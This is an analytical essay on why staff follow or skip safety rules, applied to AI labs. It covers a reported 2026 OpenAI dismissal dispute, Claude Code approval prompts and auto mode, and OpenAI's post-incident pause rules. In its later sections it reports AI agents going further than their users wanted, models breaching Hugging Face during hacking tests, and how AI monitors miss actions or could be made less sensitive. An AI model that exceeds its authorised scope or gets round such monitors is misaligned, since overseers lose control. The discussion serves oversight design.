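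Employees reported how often they followed rules, how often they did so when nobody would know, and how often they broke them. They also answered questions about legitimacy, shared values, the chance that a supervisor would notice a breach, and what would happen if the supervisor noticed. In the bank, rule-following was more strongly linked to legitimacy and shared values together than to expected detection and punishment.

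In the larger study, legitimacy and shared values again predicted all three kinds of behaviour, but so did the expectation of getting caught. Blader and Tyler also compared the two approaches as wholes, using the employees' own reports. Self-regulation better predicted deference and rule-breaking but, to their surprise, command and control better predicted ordinary compliance. This makes sense if much ordinary compliance happens in front of a supervisor. It suggests that a lab could rely more on monitoring to get staff to complete steps that leave a record, such as signing off a release, and more on legitimacy to get them to do those steps carefully.

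Tyler cites an estimate from his earlier workplace research with Blader that incentives account for about 10% of the variation in employees' behaviour. This is close to the 11% implied by Trang and Brendel's correlation for the certainty of punishment. In *Out of fear or desire*, Son (2011) surveyed 602 American employees and found that intrinsic motives explained significantly more of the variation in compliance with computer security policies than extrinsic ones such as fear of punishment.

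This evidence is weakened by overlap between the questions about legitimacy and those about compliance. One statement that Blader and Tyler used to measure legitimacy was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified", and one question about compliance was how often the employee follows the supervisor's policies. People who agree with the statement will naturally report following the policies more often. The Finnish survey had the same problem. Supervisors' ratings prevent employees from flattering themselves, but supervisors are badly placed to judge what employees do unobserved.

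The same statement also points to a danger for safety rules, because an employee who thinks it is seldom right to disobey a supervisor will probably complete or skip a review as the supervisor directs. In the study of accounting students, a supervisor's order was the only excuse with a significant effect. A lab therefore needs its staff to respect the review rule more than they respect a manager who has no authority to waive it, and a measure that covers only obedience to supervisors can't show whether they do.

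Expected detection was linked to all three kinds of behaviour in the larger study, so the Institute for Public Relations goes too far when it advises managers, based on these studies, to reduce or eliminate monitoring. In the hospitals that tracked hand-washing, monitoring worked best in units that already had good habits, so the two approaches can evidently support each other.

### Whether fair treatment causes compliance

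Fairness may have little effect on compliance. Liking their job may lead people both to call the company fair and to follow its rules, and a recent reprimand may have the opposite effect. Both surveys would then find a correlation between perceived fairness and compliance, even if treating people more fairly changed nobody's behaviour.

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made this objection in 2017 about research on policing, where Tyler's theory has had the most influence. They accepted that people who feel the police treat them fairly tend to see the police as legitimate, and that people who see the police as legitimate tend to report obeying the law. But for new training to reduce crime this way, it has to change how officers behave, the public has to notice, their opinion of the police has to improve, and they then have to break fewer laws. Nagin and Telep reviewed newer studies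 in a 2020 update, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, and still found no good evidence that this whole sequence occurs.

Tyler largely accepted that policing had too few experiments, but argued that experiments in other settings were strong enough to justify reform. A doctoral thesis by Posch gives some support to the middle of the chain. It draws on a Scottish field trial and several randomised experiments with people recruited online, and concludes that procedural justice is central to how contact with the police affects people's view of them.

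Fair treatment may well matter, but the Scottish trial shows that an organisation can try to provide it and fail. Traffic officers received instructions and leaflets meant to make roadside stops feel fairer. The researchers found that drivers' trust in the police did not improve, and that drivers in the trial areas were less satisfied than those elsewhere.

In a later trial, reported in 2022, David Weisburd and colleagues randomly assigned police officers in three American cities to intensive training in procedural justice. Recorded crime fell by about 14% in the areas those officers patrolled, compared with areas patrolled by other officers. But residents' views of police legitimacy did not differ significantly between the two. The training seems to have reduced crime, perhaps for some reason other than the one in Tyler's theory.

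The psychologist Jerald Greenberg published the most relevant workplace experiment in 1990. A manufacturer temporarily cut pay by 15% at two of its plants. At one, managers explained the reasons at length and expressed regret. At the other, they gave a short announcement with little explanation. Theft rose at both plants while the cuts lasted, but it rose more where the explanation was poor. Greenberg estimated theft from missing stock, so the result doesn't depend on employees admitting to it. But only two plants had the pay cut, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Stealing from an employer who has cut your pay is also quite different from skipping a review to meet a deadline.

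*Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following* (Borry et al., 2018) combined experiments and surveys, and found that people were more likely to follow a rule if it was written down and if the organisation applied it consistently. Organisations can do both fairly easily. Together with Greenberg's result, this is a reasonable case for explaining safety rules and applying them evenly, but nobody has run such an experiment on safety procedures in an AI lab.

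Treating fairness as a technique also raises an ethical problem. David Thacher's *The limits of procedural justice* argues that tactics for gaining compliance with the police need moral and legal scrutiny as well as tests of whether they work. A lab could persuade its staff to respect a weak testing rule by holding long, friendly consultations about it, and they would then follow the rule more faithfully even though it was still weak.

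### Rules that seem irrelevant

An employee can think their company is fair and still ignore a rule because it seems irrelevant to their job. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed this at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible-AI (RAI) procedures for finding and reducing the harm an AI system might do. Over several months of 2023, they spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions and interviewed five people.

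The organisation had a committed governance team that wrote templates, ran training and coached staff individually. The data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One filled in only the part of a design document about data sources, which she needed for her own work, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its assessments after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none.

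One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if they were mandatory, so ignoring them presumably broke no rule and was not circumvention. Filling in assessments after the system was built is more serious if the clients believed that someone had considered the risks beforehand. A lab that made such a template compulsory without persuading anyone it was useful would get similar assessments, since a form completed afterwards looks the same in the files.

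Nahar and colleagues suspected that news coverage was partly to blame. The data scientists had read many stories about race and gender bias in hiring or policing, and concluded that they needn't worry about a project that involved neither. The researchers therefore built a program that uses a language model to write short stories about harm from the user's own system. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the one employee who depends on it.

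They tested these stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in responsible AI. Each person completed part of a real assessment form, based on Microsoft's, for a project of their own, first without stories and then again with them. Some people saw the new stories, and others saw plainer ones of about the same length that a language model had written from one simple instruction.

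| Second task | Average time, first task | Average time, second task | New categories of harm found in second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| With plain stories | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.3 |
| With concrete, surprising stories | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.4 |

The difference is large for such a small study, and the stories probably caused it, because participants were randomly assigned. People who saw the plain stories often skimmed them, and one asked whether he could copy and paste a story into the form. After reading the new stories, a participant who had dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to code-writing tools conceded that such a tool could work badly for programmers who don't write in English.

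The study measured engagement during an hour-long session in which a researcher was present and participants thought aloud. Participants spent part of the extra time reading and discussing the stories, and they could ask for more. Finding more categories of harm is useful only if the harms are plausible, which the study did not check. It also did not ask whether participants thought the form was worth completing, so it is at best indirect evidence about legitimacy.

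We also don't know what participants did when they returned to work. Nahar and colleagues emailed 25 of them two months later, and nine replied. The six who had seen the new stories described changes such as stricter checks on training data, while the three others reported little. People who had changed something were probably more likely to answer, and nobody verified the replies.

A lab could easily overdo such stories. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that some of theirs were too dramatic to relate to, and one participant called a story far-fetched. An engineer who gets three implausible disaster stories with every form may conclude that the safety team doesn't understand her system. Accounts of real failures at her own lab would be less likely to have this effect, if the lab is willing to share them with its staff.

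### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 raised most of the questions in Tyler's theory. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the summary of the newspaper's account in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the dismissals concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

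OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October it added that a "thorough investigation" had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. The company did not disclose what they were.

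The day before that second statement, the three had published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the company's working norms at the time, and deny leaking information to the press about a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor. The three give quite different accounts of what they did.

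Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The letter describes that investigation as unprecedented and says internal policies "were being developed in real time". Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. When Forlini asked, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

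Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable so that people can check it for signs of trouble. He says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

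Wang had access to an executive's email. She says the executive had delegated it to her for recruiting, and that she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

If these accounts are accurate, Wang committed an error rather than a violation, since she did not mean to open the message. Balesni had something close to an authorised exemption, though executives can support a project without having approved every document that leaves the company. Korbak was doing an assigned task under rules that nobody had finished writing. If OpenAI's account is accurate, all three broke rules they knew or should have known. The public can't decide between these versions without knowing what information went where and what the policies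 said at the time.

#### Clarity, consistency, notice and voice

OpenAI could be right that the rules were clear, and the researchers right that they were unclear, if they mean different rules. A company can clearly ban sharing confidential material but have no settled policy on what employees may tell outside investigators it has invited in. The researchers' letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which OpenAI could do without discussing anyone's dismissal.

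The researchers also complain that conduct "considered normal last month" became grounds for dismissal. A company may tighten its rules, especially after a serious incident, but to be fair it must tell staff before punishing anyone under the stricter version. The complaint would be easier to judge if we knew whether other employees had shared similar material with outsiders and kept their jobs, and whether OpenAI had warned any of the three. A "pattern" of violations might suggest that OpenAI had time to warn them, but it may also have discovered the violations all at once.

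Voice means having a chance to answer before someone decides. The letter says that the three faced rumours accusing them of something involving a shared board-level memo, and that nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them. That would be a serious failing if the memo was a reason for the dismissals, but much less serious if the accusation was only office gossip. Investigators can review documents thoroughly without hearing from the people who wrote them, so OpenAI's description of its inquiry doesn't establish whether the three had a chance to answer.

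OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little. Details could reveal the information it was protecting or expose it to a lawsuit. If the violations were real, it also had reason to act. Employees who follow inconvenient confidentiality rules would lose respect for those rules if well-known researchers could ignore them without consequences. So the dismissals could support or damage the legitimacy of OpenAI's rules, depending largely on facts that most staff don't have.

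The three fired researchers say that their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders as they used to. They may have heard this directly from friends at the company, but they also have an interest in being believed. Nobody has published a measurement of the effect. When EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reviewed the dispute on 23 October, the two sides still disagreed about whether working with outside evaluators had been part of the researchers' jobs.

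We have no measurement of this effect, but a severe penalty for crossing an unclear line gives people a reason to stay far away from it. An OpenAI employee who isn't sure what she may tell METR can avoid all risk by telling it nothing, not even what the company wants it to know. This would reduce leaks but also weaken outside checks. Counting how often staff contacted outside evaluators before and after October would be a start at measuring the effect, though the end of the Hugging Face investigation would have reduced those contacts anyway.

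### When people break rules they respect

People can also respect confidentiality rules and still break them. Most people who handle trade secrets can see why a company wants to protect them. But SFU Beedie's *The hazards of Confidential Information rules in the workplace* reports that researchers found employees often had to break such rules to do their jobs effectively. Others bent the rules, meeting some of the requirements. The rules interfered with the work itself and with exchanging information with people outside the company, which some of the work required.

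Such a rule has a high c in the inequality. If the reviewers become so busy that the engineer's c rises to 60, above the 46 on the right side, she ships again, although she respects the rule as much as before. Raising m further would eventually stop her, but at some point the lab would be asking its most conscientious people to choose between feeling guilty and failing at their jobs. They may then decide that the rule was never very important, which would lower m again. The claims handler is already in this position, even if he fully agrees that client files should stay inside the firm.

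Shared values can also work against a rule. Tyler treats agreement between an employee's values and the company's as a reason to comply, which makes sense if the company's values and its rules point the same way. At an AI lab, they sometimes don't, and a researcher may then skip a test by appealing to a higher loyalty, the lab's mission. If that excuse removes 70% of the moral cost, the right side is

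10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37

and she ships, even though she thinks the rule is right.

The OpenAI letter says the three researchers acted in line with the company's mission and within its norms. Only the claim about norms bears on whether they broke a rule, since an employee can violate a policy while serving the mission. A lab that wins respect for its rules by appealing to its mission should therefore also say which rules hold even when the mission seems to require breaking them.

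## Making the rules easier to follow

People often break rules they respect because following them takes too much effort. Since the 1990s, researchers who study how people respond to security measures have argued that many of these violations are a reasonable response to a badly designed rule. If so, a company should examine the rule before it blames the staff. Making the rule easier to follow lowers c, the compliance cost in the inequality.

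### Passwords and the compliance budget

For *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse collected 139 questionnaires about passwords, around half from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. Many people had to remember several passwords, and some had to change them every month. Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the rest left the question blank, so the true share may be higher. Half also used a series such as name1, name2 and name3, which satisfied the rule but was easy to mix up, so people wrote those down too.

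Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle in which a security department finds staff working around its rules, decides they are careless and introduces stricter rules, which take more effort and lead to more workarounds. Getting around one rule also made people think less of the others. In the inequality, a high c for one rule can therefore lower m, the moral cost of a breach, for all of them.

These people were explaining their own conduct, and someone denying responsibility would also say "I was forced into changing it every month". One interviewee admitted using colleagues' passwords so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong, and an easier password system would not have stopped that. But the complaint about monthly changes was fair. In 2017 the US standards agency, NIST, advised organisations to stop requiring routine password changes.

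For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and found that the burdens and benefits people experienced or expected were key to whether they complied. People put up with security measures until the total effort reaches a threshold, and then they comply less. Beautement and colleagues advise companies to use this limited tolerance where compliance matters most.

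The idea matters because the inequality covers only one rule at a time. Suppose an engineer will tolerate 30 minutes of safety steps a day and already does 25. A new ten-minute check takes her over the limit, so she drops a step, and she may choose the easiest one to skip rather than the least important. A sensible new rule can therefore reduce compliance with a better old one. Seventeen interviews can't establish where the limit is, though, and it probably moves, because steps take less effort once they become habits.

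### When ignoring advice is rational

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, put numbers on the argument. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, points out that everyone who follows a piece of security advice pays for it daily, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. The advice does more good than harm only if

cost of following it < Δp × H

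where Δp is the reduction in a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers.

Herley's main example is phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. About 0.37% of users fell for it each year, and he assumed that each victim spent ten hours recovering, an average of 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as it would save even if it prevented every attack. Counting stolen money changed the result little because banks usually refunded it.

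Herley thought much security advice did some good, and he did not recommend ignoring it. He wanted the people who write it to drop outdated rules, rank the rest and stop treating users' time as if it had no value.

Herley's users bore the burden of following the advice and also received the benefit. At work, the burden and the benefit often fall on different people. If the claims handler follows the data policy, he loses an afternoon, but if he breaks it, the client may suffer. Breaking it can therefore be rational for him but bad overall. We can use Herley's formula to judge whether a rule is worth having, and the inequality to predict whether a particular person will follow it.

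The formula also works best for common, modest harms, because p can be estimated by counting past victims. Nobody has such an estimate for the worst accidents an AI lab might cause. Herley criticises security experts for quoting the worst case when users care about the average, but a bad enough worst case can make up most of the average. A disaster that costs $100 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $10 million a year, although it costs nothing in almost every year.

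#### A ten-minute check

Suppose a company makes 500 staff do a ten-minute check six times a day, 220 working days a year, and staff time costs $100 an hour. Suppose also that a serious incident would cost $50 million, and that the check lowers its yearly probability from 2% to 1%.

- Time spent: 500 × 6 × 10 minutes = 500 hours a day
- Cost: 500 × 220 × $100 = $11 million a year
- Expected loss prevented: 0.01 × $50 million = $0.5 million a year

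The check costs 22 times as much as it saves. To break even, it would have to take about 27 seconds. Alternatively, the company could check only the riskiest cases. If 2% of cases account for 80% of the preventable loss, checking just those would cost $220,000 and prevent $400,000 in losses.

If the incident would instead cost $5 billion, the original check prevents an expected loss of $50 million a year, far more than the check costs. A company that can't estimate the harm can't tell whether the check is worth its cost, but it can at least measure how long the check takes.

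Even a rule that is well worth the hour a day it takes will tempt people to cheat if they still have to fit eight hours' work into the remaining seven. In the base example, the engineer's excuse had reduced the right side of the inequality to 30. Suppose the lab finds her a reviewer on Friday instead of Monday, which lowers c from 40 to 25. Because c is now below 30, she waits, although she still believes the excuse and the penalty is the same.

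A quicker review might not be enough for an engineer who has already shipped forty unreviewed changes without consequences. Her expected punishment has fallen from 10 to about 3, so the right side is only 23, and she ships without review even when the burden of waiting is 25. The lab would have to make the review even quicker or also start responding to breaches.

### Protections that staff invent

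People who can't follow a rule may still try to achieve its purpose. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company and found that many employees who broke security policy took precautions of their own. One employee had no encrypted memory stick, so they used an ordinary one and deleted the file afterwards. The researchers call these precautions shadow security.

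Of the 118 employees, 47 described security measures that slowed their work and 53 described measures that blocked it. Thirty-eight had found their own solutions because IT support was slow. Another 37 wrote down passwords for accounts they rarely used and then tried to keep the list safe. Thirteen mentioned people borrowing colleagues' accounts because their own took too long to set up. One new team member had waited about four months for access and got it shortly before leaving. Someone else had learned to ask senders to disguise a file as another type to get it through the email filter.

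People tended to follow security measures that were easy. Nineteen employees said they behaved securely because the measure took little effort or came with something they were already doing. In one new wing, staff would have no fixed desks, so nobody could leave papers out overnight.

Protections that staff devise themselves cover only the dangers they understand. For example, deleting a file from a memory stick often leaves the data recoverable. Staff often followed their managers' lead, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. Eight employees said that the company seemed to ignore the problems they reported. If such employees stop complaining and work around the rules instead, the security department may conclude that the rules work.

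The counts show how many participants raised each problem. Because the participants were volunteers who had answered a notice in the company newsletter, the counts are not rates for the whole company, but they do suggest where to look for problems. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend using workarounds as the starting point for better rules. For example, if engineers who skip a lab's formal review usually ask a colleague to glance at the change, the lab could let a colleague do a quick, recorded review of small changes.

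### Barcode checks in hospitals

Evidence from hospitals depends less on what people say in interviews. In many hospitals, a nurse scans the barcodes on a medicine and on the patient's wristband, and a computer warns the nurse if they don't match. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals through observation, interviews, staff meetings and computer records. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes.

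In a month of records from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the medicine check 10.3% of the time and the patient check 4.2% of the time. The system prompted them for a reason.

| Recorded reason (selected) | Medicine checks overridden | Patient checks overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode would not scan, no cause given | 24,620 | 318 |
| Barcode missing or unreadable | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Flat battery or other equipment failure | 575 | 1,334 |
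| Procedure did not fit the situation, such as a patient in isolation | 259 | 703 |
| Scanning slower or harder than the alternative | 35 | 12 |
| All overrides with a classifiable reason | 31,772 | 6,035 |

According to these records, nurses usually bypassed scanning because the scan failed, and hardly ever to save time. Some patients had chewed their wristbands, and on some medicines a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it. But the nurses supplied these reasons themselves, and it is safer to tell an employer that a barcode would not scan than to admit being in a hurry.

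The override records also missed some of the most worrying workarounds. Nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes, carts or their own belts and scanned those instead of the wristbands. The computer then recorded that the patient had been checked correctly.

The hospitals still had good reason to repair the scan rather than abolish it. In one year at the four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change what they were doing, for example by switching to a different medicine or patient. One hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to equipment and policy reduced several workarounds, though they don't say by how much.

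Newer systems have not solved the problem. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) used data from four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. Trained students accompanied 272 nurses, who didn't know exactly what the students were recording. The nurses gave medicines 5,793 times and used at least one workaround in 62.7% of those cases. This is far above the American override rates, partly because an observer can see workarounds that leave no record.

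Workload had the strongest association with workarounds. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with at least six patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer. If half of the cases on the less busy wards involved a workaround, about 85% would on the busier ones. Some of the difference could come from the equipment, since each hospital used different software and the average number of patients per nurse also varied between hospitals. Still, it makes sense that the same scan is a greater burden on a nurse when other patients are waiting. A rule that people followed easily when a department was fully staffed may become too hard to follow after staff cuts.

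*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, found reports that the many steps in barcode systems slowed nurses down, but also reports that the systems saved time compared with paper. Employers probably get more credit for a new safety step if it replaces an old one.

### Supplying an approved AI tool

The obvious remedy for the claims handler is an approved tool that can accept his ninety-page file, because a good tool lowers c. A ban leaves him with the same file and the same deadline.

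Many of the Australian infrastructure operators interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues took this approach, most often with Microsoft Copilot. Some restricted public chatbots only once staff had an alternative. Their leaders thought that approved tools reduced the risk, but staff kept using unapproved ones too. Some staff found that the official tool lacked features they wanted, and others had formed their habits before it arrived. Some operators planned their spending in four- or five-year cycles, which could delay the purchase of an approved tool.

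These are leaders' impressions, without before-and-after measurements. But in the security company Netskope's network records, described earlier, the share of users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% as company accounts spread.

But the number of people using personal accounts could have risen even as their share fell. If 100 people used AI in the first year and 200 in the second, the number using personal accounts would have risen from 78 to 94. Employers may also have introduced blocks, warnings or training in the same year, so neither the interviews nor the network records isolate the effect of supplying a tool. An employer could isolate it by introducing the tool in randomly chosen offices first, as suggested earlier, and counting uploads to personal accounts.

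Approved tools also bring risks. One Australian participant described AI analysis that could reveal what a colleague earned, without anyone breaking an access rule. Employees may have permission to open thousands of files that they would never have found without the tool. The insurer should therefore check who can open which files before connecting a tool to them.

### Approval prompts for AI agents

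Some checks take almost no effort and still fail. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, and the user can agree with a keystroke. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, puts the figure at 97%.

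In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The command would not really have run, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results are better evidence that people stop reading prompts than a high approval rate is, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve 99% of them.

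When prompts are constant, people learn to click through them because nearly every time they approve one, nothing bad happens and the work continues. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each prompt properly takes 20 seconds. A user would then spend about five and a half hours reading for every dangerous command they caught. After hundreds of harmless prompts, they would have little reason to expect a dangerous one.

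Habit can't be the whole explanation, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment that contained none of their own work. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the experiment to support a product that replaces the prompts.

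Many users had already reduced the number of permission prompts they saw. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 43% of active command-line users had let the agent run general-purpose programs such as Python without asking, which in practice lets it do nearly anything. Anthropic offers these settings, so using them is circumvention only where an employer forbids it.

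The replacement, called auto mode, uses a second AI system to check the agent's riskier actions and block those that look dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both checks would have blocked 943. That is a small gain for so many interruptions, but the result applies to people who approve requests without checking them carefully. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and Anthropic employees had refused some of those actions when asked to approve them. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

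People seem to pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. When Claude Code presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. Many probably wanted a different design rather than a safer one, but they had evidently read the plans. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding and switches to manual approval when the work affects other teams, saving his effort for cases where a mistake would hurt someone else.

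### Slow reviews and late tests at labs

The engineer's review might take half an hour, but she has to wait from Thursday to Monday for it. Most of her compliance cost is therefore the queue. Queues grow quickly when reviewers have little spare time. In a standard simple model, with one reviewer and changes that arrive at random, the average wait before a review begins is

t × u / (1 − u)

where t is the average length of a review and u is the share of the reviewer's time that is already taken. With half-hour reviews, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time keeps people waiting for 2 hours on average. At 95%, the wait is 9.5 hours, which is more than a working day. A lab that trims its review team until everyone is always busy saves some wages and gives its engineers a strong reason to skip the review.

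Reviewers could also review small changes separately, so that a three-line fix doesn't wait behind a long one. But the lab would need to define "small" carefully, because a three-line change can disable a safety filter, and engineers would soon learn to split a large change into small ones.

A safety test can also come too late to matter. If a lab has announced a launch for Thursday and a test result is due on Wednesday evening, only an alarming result is likely to change the plan. The testers still do all the work, but in Herley's terms, Δp is close to zero. After a few such tests, they may reasonably wonder why they should be thorough.

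The lab should run the test while it is still easy to act on a bad result. A fault that takes two days to fix in the middle of training might take three weeks just before launch. This is a practical reason for the checkpoint OpenAI has proposed during training. An early test can't fully replace a late one, because the model continues to change, but a short repeat on the final version may be enough if the main test has already found the serious faults. The compressed testing reported at OpenAI is a different problem, because staff there had too little time to do the testing.

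### Delays worth keeping

Some safety work has to take time, and a lab that treats every delay as bad design will remove useful checks along with needless delays. A flat battery delays a nurse without protecting anyone, but scanning a patient's wristband protects the patient. Hospital staff who scanned a copy on the doorframe had an understandable reason, which was to let the patient sleep, but they skipped the only part of the procedure that confirms who is in the bed.

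One way to tell needless friction from useful friction is to ask which failure a step catches, and whether it would still catch that failure if it took no time. A code review needs someone to read the change, but it would work just as well without the queue, so the queue is needless friction. Sometimes the delay itself is the safeguard. Temporary, narrowly limited access to model weights inconveniences researchers, but it also slows down a thief. A pause after an alarm gives people time to find out what happened before the problem gets worse.

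A lab can keep these delays and still lower c, because c includes only the burden on the person who has to comply. If the release date moved automatically whenever a review was outstanding, the engineer would lose little by waiting, even if the review took as long as before. The lab would absorb the delay instead, which is fair if it wants the protection. Only someone with power over the release date can arrange this, and that person may be the one most eager to launch on Thursday.

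## Checks on managers who can waive the rules

Punishment, legitimacy and easier rules all work on people who have to follow a rule, but they may do less to restrain a manager who can waive it. If a launch manager uses that authority to excuse the engineer from her review, nobody has broken a rule, so there is nothing to punish. The manager may respect the rule and still sincerely think this is the kind of case that waivers are for. A quicker review won't help much either if the manager responds by bringing the launch forward.

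Several of the lab cases centered on managers who could waive the rules, such as the OpenAI executives who reportedly answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release date. A lab can't abolish waivers, because an engineer whose approval system crashes at night needs someone who can authorize an exception. But it can make waivers harder to grant carelessly and harder to hide.

### Stopping unless someone justifies going on

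When OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June 2026 that a hacking test need not stop, the test would continue by default unless somebody made a case against it. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced that August reverses this default for the most severe alerts, so work must pause unless staff can conclusively show that the alert is false.

The two defaults lead to different decisions only when people are unsure whether an alert is real. Suppose the responders think there is a 30% chance that it is. Under the old practice, a junior responder would have had to persuade a manager to stop an expensive test that was probably fine, but under the new rule the manager has to persuade the responder to call the alert false.

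Some invented numbers show when this makes sense. If a pause costs $200,000 in idle computers and ignoring a real alert costs $50 million, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds

$200,000 / $50,000,000 = 0.4%

People can rarely be that sure in half an hour. If ignoring the alert would cost only $400,000, the break-even chance is 50%, and a rule that stopped work at every doubt would waste a lot of money. OpenAI therefore has good reason to limit the rule to severe alerts.

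The pause may still come an hour after the monitoring system detects a problem, because OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes for the alert itself. That would have been fast enough in July, since OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since made some stops automatic. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, research systems can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and training work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. When a stop is automatic, a manager has no one to pressure into letting the work continue. The manager could still ask someone to make the monitor less sensitive, so changes to the monitor need safeguards as strong as those on the work it monitors.

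In August OpenAI was also building software to end a test if the staff it pages don't respond quickly. That would be the opposite of what happened on the eve of the Challenger launch, when people took the engineers' silence for agreement.

The rule's main weakness is that it sets no numerical threshold for "conclusively". The research team whose work is at stake also helps decide whether the alert is false. A lab could reduce the pressure by giving that decision to someone with no stake in the run and requiring them to write down the evidence.

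A rule that requires a pause also needs to say when work can resume, or a manager can obey it and restart almost immediately. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after taking the compromised service offline, and the break-in followed. It was more careful with its training runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer delay for certain large runs. The company restarted a large run on 28 August, once it had new safety and security requirements in place. That pause had a condition for restarting, but OpenAI both wrote the condition and judged that it had been met.

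### Second approvals and written exceptions

A lab can also require two people to agree to an exception. Suppose a manager who receives an unjustified request grants it 20% of the time. If a second approver makes the same mistake equally often and independently, both will approve only 4% of unjustified requests. But if the second approver simply goes along with the manager half the time, the share is

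0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12%

A second approver whose bonus or promotion depends on the first is an even weaker check. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend that safety staff report to people who aren't responsible for release dates, and that managers under pressure to ship have no power to override a safety delay.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic documented in detail a role resembling an executive risk officer. Seven of the 12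 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

These scores measure what companies wrote down by December 2025, and a company may have good checks that it hasn't published. But vague wording makes it harder for an engineer to object when a leader wants an exception, because a phrase like "as appropriate" gives the engineer little to point to, unlike "two people must approve".

OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, so the group is not a second approver. After the Hugging Face incident, the company promised to specify who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. An engineer told to skip a step could use such a list to check whether the person telling her has the authority to waive it. A lab could also let any responder stop a run but require two senior people from different departments to agree before restarting it.

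#### What to record

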